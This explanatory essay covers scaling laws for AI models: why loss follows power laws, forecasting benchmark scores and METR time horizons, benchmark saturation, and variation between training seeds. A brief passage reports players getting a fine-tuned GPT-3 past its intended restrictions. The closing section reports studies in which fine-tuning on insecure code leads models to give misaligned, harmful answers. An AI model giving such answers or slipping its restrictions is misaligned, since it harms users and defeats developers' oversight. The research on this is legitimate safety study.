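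They trained a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems they had held back. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they extrapolated from 16,000 hours to 45,000. These forecasts extend only two or three times as far as the data, compared with over 300 times for Delphi. Each forecast also continues the run that supplied its data, which is easier than predicting a much larger model from small ones.

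The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that did better with little computation had lower ceilings than others, so a developer who compared them only in short runs could choose the wrong one.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this curve with a simpler formula, in which the share of problems solved rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation. Both fitted the data very well and reliably predicted results in mathematics up to about twice the computation covered by the fitted data. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable because training was noisier. The logarithmic formula must eventually fail, since it would pass 100%. But most runs end long before the curve levels off, so few developers can learn much about the ceiling from their own data.

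### Why a power law?

Nobody knows for certain why loss follows a power law. Simon and colleagues list several proposed explanations, most of which attribute the power law to structure in the data.

One explanation for the power law is geometric. Although a photograph contains thousands of numbers, realistic photographs may differ in only a few dozen important ways. Suppose the data vary along d such dimensions and the network divides this space into N regions, with a straight-line approximation in each. The width of a region is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a straight-line approximation to a smooth curve grows as the square of that width, and the squared error grows as its fourth power, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). The implied number of dimensions depends heavily on which fit one accepts. An exponent of 0.34 would imply about 12, and Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would imply about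 53.

A different explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity, which interfere with each other. In a layer with m neurons, the squared overlap between two random patterns averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, its number of weights, N, grows as m³, and the interference falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent 1/3 is close to 0.34, but a match with one number could easily be a coincidence.

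The loss could also follow a power law because the tasks do. Suppose predicting text requires a vast number of separate skills, and the need for the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+s). If a network has learned the n most common skills, the skills it lacks have a combined frequency proportional to n⁻ˢ. If every skill takes the same number of weights, the loss of a network with N weights falls as N⁻ˢ, and each increase in size mostly adds rarer skills.

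All three of these produce power laws, so the shape of the curve cannot show which is right. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) similarly points out that different limits on a network (too little data, too restricted a model and unfinished training) can all produce similar learning curves.

A better test is to predict the exponent from the data before training anything. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did this for the effect of adding data in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token is to predict given more of the preceding text. Their formula combines these two measurements and has no adjustable constants.

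Roughly, more data lets a network detect weaker correlations and so use more distant tokens. Suppose the correlation between tokens falls as 1/n at a distance of n tokens, and the avoidable uncertainty falls as 1/√n with n tokens of context. With 100 times as much data, the noise in the measured correlations is ten times smaller, so the network can detect correlations ten times further away. The avoidable loss therefore falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.25.

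Cagnetta and colleagues compared their predictions with two kinds of language model trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles, and found a very close match. This is probably the best evidence so far that theorists can derive a scaling law from something more basic. But the theory applies only when data is the limiting factor, so it does not predict the effect of adding weights. Simon and colleagues noted this progress but listed the general problem as still open.

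### A law like Boyle's

Scaling laws are in much the same position as Boyle's law before the kinetic theory of gases. Boyle published his law in 1662, and people could use it for about two centuries before Maxwell and Boltzmann firmly established its molecular explanation. Simon and colleagues draw this comparison and add Kepler's laws of planetary motion as another case where measurement came long before explanation.

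Boyle's law is easier to use, however, because its exponent is the same in any thin gas and doesn't have to be measured again for each one. Developers have to fit a new scaling law for each combination of data, design and training method.

Kinetic theory also explains when Boyle's law fails. Molecules take up space and attract one another, and these effects matter more as the gas is compressed, so physicists can estimate the pressure at which the law's error will reach 1%. Scaling laws for networks have no comparable derivation, so developers know a scaling law's limits mainly from cases where it has failed.

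### Where the laws fail

Changing the mix of training data can change the constants and the best balance between model size and amount of data. Besiroglu and colleagues mention earlier research in which the best number of tokens per weight was lower for better data. The choice of test text also matters. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 models and tracked how the gaps in loss between kinds of text changed with scale. They warn that a clean average trend can hide such differences, so a forecast that is right for text as a whole may be wrong for one dialect or subject.

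Researchers also have to refit the curve when they change the architecture or the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. Hestness and colleagues found that improvements to these changed the height of the curve but not its slope, which would make the correction simple. But Simon and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that the exponents may also depend on the architecture and optimizer.

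The formula may be slightly wrong. It assumes that a shortage of weights and a shortage of data raise the loss separately, so the two increases can be added. *Predictable Scale* (2025) trained about 1,000 models and added a term for the interaction between the two shortages. *Skaling* (2026) used the same collection of models to test another law that links them. When the fit used only an L-shaped selection of model sizes and data amounts, Hoffmann's formula had about six times the new law's error on the most distant models. With the full collection, the two laws did about equally well on those models, but Hoffmann's formula still had roughly two to three times the new law's error on the other tests.

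Training on 100 billion tokens ten times is less useful than training on a trillion different ones, but the formula treats the two as equal because it assumes that every token is new. The formula also implies that more weights always help, although a model with far more weights than training tokens can memorise its training text and get worse at predicting other text. In Hoffmann's data, five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight were outliers, some with losses up to 70% higher than those of models trained with similar computation. Besiroglu and colleagues left these five out of their fit.

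Some curves also bend, which a single power law cannot represent. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* gives the example of multi-digit arithmetic, where progress can speed up partway along. It fits such curves with a formula that smoothly joins several power laws, each with its own slope. This works well when the data include the start of the bend, but no fit can reveal a bend that begins beyond the largest model measured. Similarly, someone who measured steam only above 120 °C would see its volume shrink smoothly as it cooled, with no sign that it would turn to water at 100 °C.

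## Does a predictable loss make benchmark scores predictable?

A predictable loss makes benchmark scores only partly predictable. Developers who can forecast a model's loss can expect the model to beat smaller ones on most tests, but they may still be badly wrong about any particular test. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compared this to the weather, and a participant in the online exchange about gases later made the same comparison.

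### Smooth loss and sudden skills

Their clearest example was arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than six billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion weights got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a four-choice test of knowledge in many subjects on which guessing gets 25%. Versions with fewer than six billion weights scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

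The loss can fall smoothly through jumps like these because any one skill affects very little of the text. Suppose predicting one token in a million requires adding three-digit numbers, and learning to add them lowers a model's loss on those tokens by 5. Its average loss then falls by 0.000005. A forecast that was off by 0.2% would be very good, but on a loss of 2 that error is 0.004, which is 800 times as large as the drop.

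Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that a skill may stay unknown until someone happens to ask for it. Until then, there are no scores for that skill to extrapolate from. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for their stories, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating the performance of smaller models isn't enough to predict such abilities. Their conclusion was disputed because whether a small model has an ability can depend on how strictly one marks its answers.

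### Ten correct steps

Suppose an answer needs ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is that probability multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy on each step | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model with a step accuracy of 0.5 would get about one answer in a thousand right. On a test of 100 questions it would very likely score zero, as would a model with a step accuracy of 0.3, even though the first is much better at the steps. As step accuracy improved, someone who marked only the final answers would see scores stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly.

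Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many sudden abilities are artefacts of this kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that the jumps appear under all-or-nothing measures such as exact match, while the probabilities models give to individual tokens improve smoothly. GPT-3's addition scores fit this fairly well. If each sum has four digits and the model gets each digit right independently, the scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to digit accuracies of about 32%, 53% and 95%. That is still a large improvement, but it looks much less sudden.

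The example shows that a score can jump without any jump in the underlying skill, but researchers still have to check for each task whether step accuracy improves smoothly. The steps may also depend on one another. If a model gets all ten steps wrong when it misunderstands a problem and all ten right otherwise, a step accuracy of 0.80 gives 80% correct answers, instead of the 11% expected if the steps were independent.

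The jump in the example still matters. A person who needs a working program has little use for one that is nine-tenths correct. A forecaster who predicts a step accuracy of 0.95 when the true value is 0.93 will predict 60% correct answers when the model gets 48%, so a two-point error becomes a 12-point error.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but that others persist, sometimes as a split between runs with different training seeds. Lourie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their 2026 review of small-scale experiments. Forecasting therefore depends less on whether an ability is "really" sudden than on whether someone can find a measure that changes smoothly and convert it into the score people care about.

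### Forecasting a score directly

Before training of GPT-4 was complete, OpenAI forecast both its loss and how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The forecasts used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. For HumanEval, the researchers extrapolated the average of −log(pass rate), which they assumed would fall as a power of computation. Measuring the pass rate over many attempts captures rare successes, such as those of a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts and would nearly always score zero on a single try.

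The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the group they chose to show. They reported that it was nearly as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable, because smaller models solved them too rarely to provide a trend to extrapolate, but sudden gains are also most likely on those problems.

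The logarithm also reduces the effect of the ten steps to a constant factor. If p is the accuracy on each step, then −ln(p¹⁰) is ten times −ln p. So if either follows a power law, the other does too, with the same exponent.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in computation on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of training tokens to weights stays fixed. Suppose ten times as much computation halves −ln(accuracy). If a model scores 50%, one trained with ten times the computation would score 71%, and one trained with a hundred times the computation would score 84%. Accuracy levels off at 100% under this law, with no extra term needed to cap it.

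### From loss to score

Most forecasters go by way of the loss. They first predict the loss with a scaling law, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve such as

score = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(k(L − m))).

Here g is the score from guessing, L is the loss, m is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and k sets how steeply the score rises as the loss falls. For a four-choice test, g is 0.25. If m is 2 and k is 10, a model with a loss of 2.5 scores 25.5%, barely better than guessing. At a loss of 2.2 it scores 34%, at 2.0 it scores 62.5%, and at 1.8 it scores 91%.

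The same error in the forecast loss therefore affects the predicted score much more at some losses than at others. If the forecast is 2.00 and the true loss is 2.05, the predicted score is nine points too high. At a loss of 2.5, an error of the same size would hardly change the predicted score. Small models' results are also little help in predicting the rise, because these models all score about 25% by guessing, and nobody can work out m from those scores.

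Researchers use the loss to predict benchmark scores because it summarises the effects of model size and amount of training data well. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) explains that two models with the same loss tend to get similar scores, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. A later review by Lourie and colleagues describes evidence that this holds across changes in scale, training settings, architecture and the way text is divided into tokens. But it holds only if the pre-training data stays the same, and developers often change their data.

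Meta used this two-step method for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. Its researchers predicted the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, rather than on general text, and converted that into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. On a set of school science questions called the ARC Challenge, they extrapolated over an about 10,000-fold increase in computation and slightly underestimated the final score. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) builds on the same idea to choose a mixture of training data. Its method needed more than 200 collections of test text to convert losses into benchmark scores accurately, so a single average loss evidently leaves out much of the information needed to predict those scores.

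A version that needs less computation uses a "ladder" of small models that follow the same recipe as the large one. In 2024, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI built a ladder with about 1% of the computation used for their target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They predicted the target models' scores to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but their average error on four others was about seven points.

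*Hinted Scaling Laws* addresses the problem of small models that score zero by giving models hints of varying strength. It measures how accuracy depends on hint strength and the amount of computation, then extrapolates to larger models with no hint. A small model that can never solve a problem unaided may solve it often with a strong hint, so its scores become informative. The method assumes that models progress smoothly from needing fewer hints to needing none. For the main results, the researchers chose combinations of models and benchmarks in which some models scored zero without hints and others did not, which makes the results a fair test of whether the method can handle zero scores.

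### Common factors

Training a ladder of models costs money. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto avoided this by using the published scores of about 100 existing models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and the researchers found that a few common factors accounted for most of the differences in scores. Within a family of models, such as Llama 2, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation, although some families reached higher values than others with the same computation.

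To forecast a new score, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to these factors. They could predict several supposedly sudden abilities from weaker models, and GPT-4's performance on tasks requiring many actions from its scores on simpler tests. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) develops this into a fuller statistical model. It uses hidden capabilities to explain the correlations between benchmarks, and it allows for differences between model families.

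This factor is the closest thing in benchmark forecasting to a temperature, a single number that predicts many different readings. But it may not measure the same thing when developers change their methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can shift scores substantially without changing pre-training compute. It also cites evidence that training models on tasks like those in the test makes their scores look more predictable. When developers do this, the factor partly measures how well they prepared their models for the benchmarks.

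### How often the forecasts work

Lourie, Hu and Cho took 46 standard test tasks from an earlier study and sorted them by how scores changed as the loss fell. Scores improved smoothly on only 18 tasks (39%), following a nearly straight line after a simple transformation. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, varied too much to show a pattern or showed no trend.

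Which text the researchers used to measure the loss also mattered. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible ending to a short passage, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when the researchers measured the loss on web text. When they measured it on computer code, one collection seemed much better than the other. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, switching the text reversed which collection looked better.

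Two research groups can get different patterns on the same benchmark. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two earlier projects. On CommonsenseQA, scores moved up and down in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, possibly because the projects used different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ scores showed no trend in one project, but only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

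That last case suggests that a careful forecaster could do better than 39%. The largest model in that project had only a billion weights, and some of the abrupt rises were S-shaped curves that another formula might fit. But a better formula cannot help much when a score is mostly noise, and a developer usually won't know in advance whether a new benchmark will have that problem.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws (2026)* trains a neural network, instead of using a fixed formula, to continue a model's record of benchmark scores from the earlier scores and the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. This is good evidence that averaging the loss over all tokens discards useful information. But the method needs the early part of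 a model's record, and an average error of two points doesn't rule out a few large errors.

### Why averages are steadier

In 2024, David Owen of the research organisation Epoch AI found that average benchmark scores could be predicted more accurately than scores on individual tasks. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computation, the typical error was six percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks. For individual tasks in the larger BIG-Bench collection, it was 18 points.

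Part of the reason is the square-root rule from the theory of gases. If the errors on 23 tasks were independent, averaging would reduce an error of 18 points to about four. The actual error of six points suggests that the errors partly move together, though the 18 and the six do not come from exactly the same tasks. Averages also rise smoothly when sudden gains on individual tasks come at different amounts of computation. If each of 100 tasks jumps from 0% to 100% at a different amount, their average rises one point at a time. The average can't be used to predict which skill will come next, so it would be little help to someone worried about one dangerous skill.

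Sampling error also makes benchmark scores harder to predict. By the same rule, a score of 50% on 100 questions has a typical error of five points from the choice of questions alone. The loss has a much smaller sampling error because developers can easily measure it on millions of tokens.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for another reason, which Schaeffer and colleagues examined in later work. The loss on the correct answer depends only on the probability the model gives that answer, but the score depends on whether any wrong option gets a higher probability. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the most probable wrong option 0.25, while a larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The loss on the correct answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities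 of particular wrong answers will change, which scaling laws for the loss don't cover.

### Trends over time

Many forecasts ignore computation and loss and extend a line through past results plotted by date. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than the expert, so the horizon measures the task's difficulty, not how long the model works.

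To estimate the time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's results on individual tasks can be much more consistent. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

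METR also reports 80% horizons but not 99% ones. If the success rate at t hours is 1/(1 + t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, then an h of 40 hours gives a 99% horizon of about 24 minutes. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to check such a figure, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled roughly every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR published its latest results, from a new set of evaluations, in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

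Forecasters who used the older trend were too cautious. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Less than two months later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. Starting from five hours, a seven-month doubling time gives about 16 hours after a year, while a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 50, which is above the 40-hour threshold in her forecast.

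So the exponential shape has held up well, but the growth rate has changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI systems helping with AI research. Epoch AI also found an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

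A changing slope is unsurprising because a trend over time, unlike a scaling law, depends on how much companies spend and what their researchers invent. It is more like a chart of steam engine pressure by year of construction than like Boyle's law.

### What the time horizon measures

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the gaps between models on a logarithmic chart stay the same, and so does the slope. The error would still affect a judgment about whether a model can already do a particular week-long project. ErnestScribbler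 could not test whether METR's human experts were more skilled on harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

Equal steps on the chart may also represent unequal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so we can't really say whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. This is a good reason not to treat equal increases in the horizon as equal gains in capability, but the objection goes a little far, because a forecast of how long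 a task models will finish next year can be right or wrong even if the units are unequal.

METR chose tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, but most work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI reported and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure was about 16 minutes, after an adjustment, and Google's was nine minutes.

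These comparisons show that a forecast can be accurate for one collection of tasks and far too high for another. They don't show that METR's trend is wrong, since the companies measured different tasks. The new METR evaluations included some tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a useful test of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. The best recent models were nevertheless "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. The gap seems to be closing, but there are too few such tasks to measure how fast.

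### When a benchmark saturates

A benchmark saturates when models get nearly everything right. FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, saturated in little more than a year. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated.

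A benchmark score stops being informative near the top of its range. An improvement that triples a model's odds of solving a problem raises a score of 50% to 75%, but a score of 97.6% only to 99.2%. The second gain is less than one extra problem on a 50-problem test, and mistakes in the answer key can easily affect the score more than that. A flat score near the top therefore doesn't show whether progress has slowed. Some safety cases also need to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and a saturated test can't help with that.

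Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but a given set of tasks can only measure them up to some length. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of its tasks were long enough to be difficult for the model. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimates also became more sensitive to the choice of statistical method. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its analysis cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less.

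The usual remedy is to add harder tasks, which can change the trend as well as extend it. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. GPT-5's horizon therefore grew by factors of 2.4 and 3.6 relative to theirs, although none of the models had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

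Harder tasks are also expensive to calibrate. Having two experts attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Most of the human times in METR's newest set are estimates instead of measurements, so the length of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra can reportedly complete, about a work week, is also partly an estimate.

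## How much do networks trained by the same recipe differ?

Most forecasts of loss and benchmark scores rest on one training run at each model size, because large runs are too expensive to repeat. This is reasonable if two networks trained by the same recipe are as alike as two tanks of gas. Experiments with smaller networks suggest that they have nearly the same average loss and accuracy on ordinary inputs. They differ much more in their individual answers and in how they handle unusual inputs, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

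### Average accuracy

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained an image-recognition network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the training seed. Average accuracy on 10,000 test photographs was 94.42%, with a typical spread between runs of 0.15 percentage points. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, but training many times and keeping the best run would barely improve the network. When Jordan split the test photographs into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

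Errors on different photographs were also close to independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. Suppose a share εᵢ of all runs gets photograph i wrong. With independent errors, the variance of the error rate on n photographs is

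(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This predicts a spread of 0.145 points, and the measured spread was 0.149. Jordan estimated from the small excess that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs would vary between seeds by only 0.033 points.

This is the same square-root rule that applies to gases, with test photographs in place of molecules. It makes the number of mistakes predictable, but two networks with the same score can still make different mistakes.

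Language models show the same pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent at each size, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, where the loss had spiked during training. The runs agreed only moderately on individual answers. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5 at the end of training. If chance agreement is 25%, as on a four-choice test with evenly spread answers, two models with a kappa of 0.5 choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

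The loss also seems to vary little between seeds. Marin forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, which would have taken some luck if changing the seed could change the loss by much more than that.

Models with similar losses can still make different predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities from five PolyPythias runs at each model size. The runs' predictions first became more alike as the models learned how common each token was, then diverged as they began to use context. The larger models' predictions later became more alike again, but the smallest models' did not. The loss fell throughout, so the predictions were getting closer to the true probabilities even while they diverged.

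The runs' predictions were most similar for frequent tokens. For rare tokens, they were less similar after training than before it, when every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability. This fits the earlier argument that training puts little "pressure" on a model's predictions in rare contexts.

### Internal representations

Networks that give different answers may still represent inputs in similar ways. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of signals that the input produces inside it. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that different models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model handles images and the other text.

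*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of this apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Some similarity scores are higher for wider networks even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling one model's inputs, which leaves only chance similarity. After the correction, the upward trend largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs, but it remained for a measure that checks whether two models place the same inputs close together. With 1,001 inputs, two unrelated models would share about 1% of each input's ten nearest neighbours.

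*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison had changed two things at once. The measures of the whole arrangement depended on exact distances, while the measure of neighbours depended only on which inputs were close. The researchers therefore joined all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links for each model, and counted how many links two models had in common. This measure covers the whole arrangement, and more capable models still agreed more on it. The trend faded when the researchers also required the distances to match. Agreement on which inputs are related therefore seems to grow with capability much more than agreement on how closely they are related.

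Both groups compared different models rather than repeated runs of one recipe, so their results are only indirect evidence of how much the random seed matters. Van der Wal and colleagues compared seeds directly and found that information about grammar and meaning was about equally easy to extract from each run's representations.

### Equal scores and different rules

The classic warning about relying on average scores is McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs agreed 93.1% of the time on average.

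The researchers then tested sentences in which the subject and object had swapped places. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies only on which words appear will predict that it does. Accuracy on these sentences ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the networks, where random guessing would score 50%. The shortcut usually works on ordinary sentences, so it hardly lowers average accuracy. If one test sentence in a thousand were of this kind, the difference between 0% and 66.2% would change the overall score by less than 0.07 percentage points.

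*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found the runs fell into two groups. Networks that used grammar were in one low region of the loss landscape, and networks that used the shortcut were in another. The networks resemble magnets below their critical temperature, which point up or down by chance.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, with different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 75.9%, with a spread of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it was 19.7%,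 with a spread of 2.4 points. Independent errors on 50,000 photographs could produce a spread of at most about 0.18 points, so the networks really differed in how well they handled pixelation. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

Larger networks with more training data had the same problem. The accuracy of thirty versions of one such network varied by about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten versions of a system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. The accuracy of these versions varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

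Jordan's results agree with this. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. Jordan's argument that variation between seeds is mostly harmless noise therefore applies to fully trained networks tested on inputs like their training data. It does not cover distribution shift, and it fails when fine-tuning is unstable. The true accuracy of a large version of BERT varied by about two points between fine-tuning runs, ten times as much as a smaller version's.

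### Skills that only some runs acquire

The random seed can also determine whether a model has a skill at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, with few in between.

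For a more realistic test, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, and replaced its last layers with random weights. They then retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test on which guessing would score about 25%. When the questions made up 10% of the data, some runs scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. With 5% questions, nearly all runs scored near zero, and with more than 20%, all of them scored roughly 25% or more. A model three times as large consistently reached that level with only 10% questions.

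The low-scoring runs had mostly failed to learn to answer in the required form, so the experiment shows more about learning a format than about acquiring knowledge. But the runs also split into two groups when measured by their loss on the answers, so strict marking doesn't explain the split.

These results suggest another explanation for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose 30% of runs acquire a skill at one model size and 60% at the next. The average over many runs rises smoothly, but a developer who trains one model at each size may see a sudden jump or no progress. Runs differ most when the chance of success is near 50%, much as samples of the random magnets differed most near their critical temperature.

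### Safeguards and misaligned answers

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models for this effect, nearly all with two seeds. They compared each model fine-tuned on insecure code with a version fine-tuned on secure code, and scored the answers of both from 0 to 10. The insecure-code version was significantly more misaligned with both seeds for two models, and with only one seed for three others.

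For Llama-3.1-70B, one of those three, the difference was 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Both seeds moved the answers in the same direction in all three models, so the seed may have affected the size of the effect more than whether it occurred. The timing also varied in Qwen3-235B, where the last saved version without detectable misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who used the first run to choose a safe stopping point would have stopped the second run too late.

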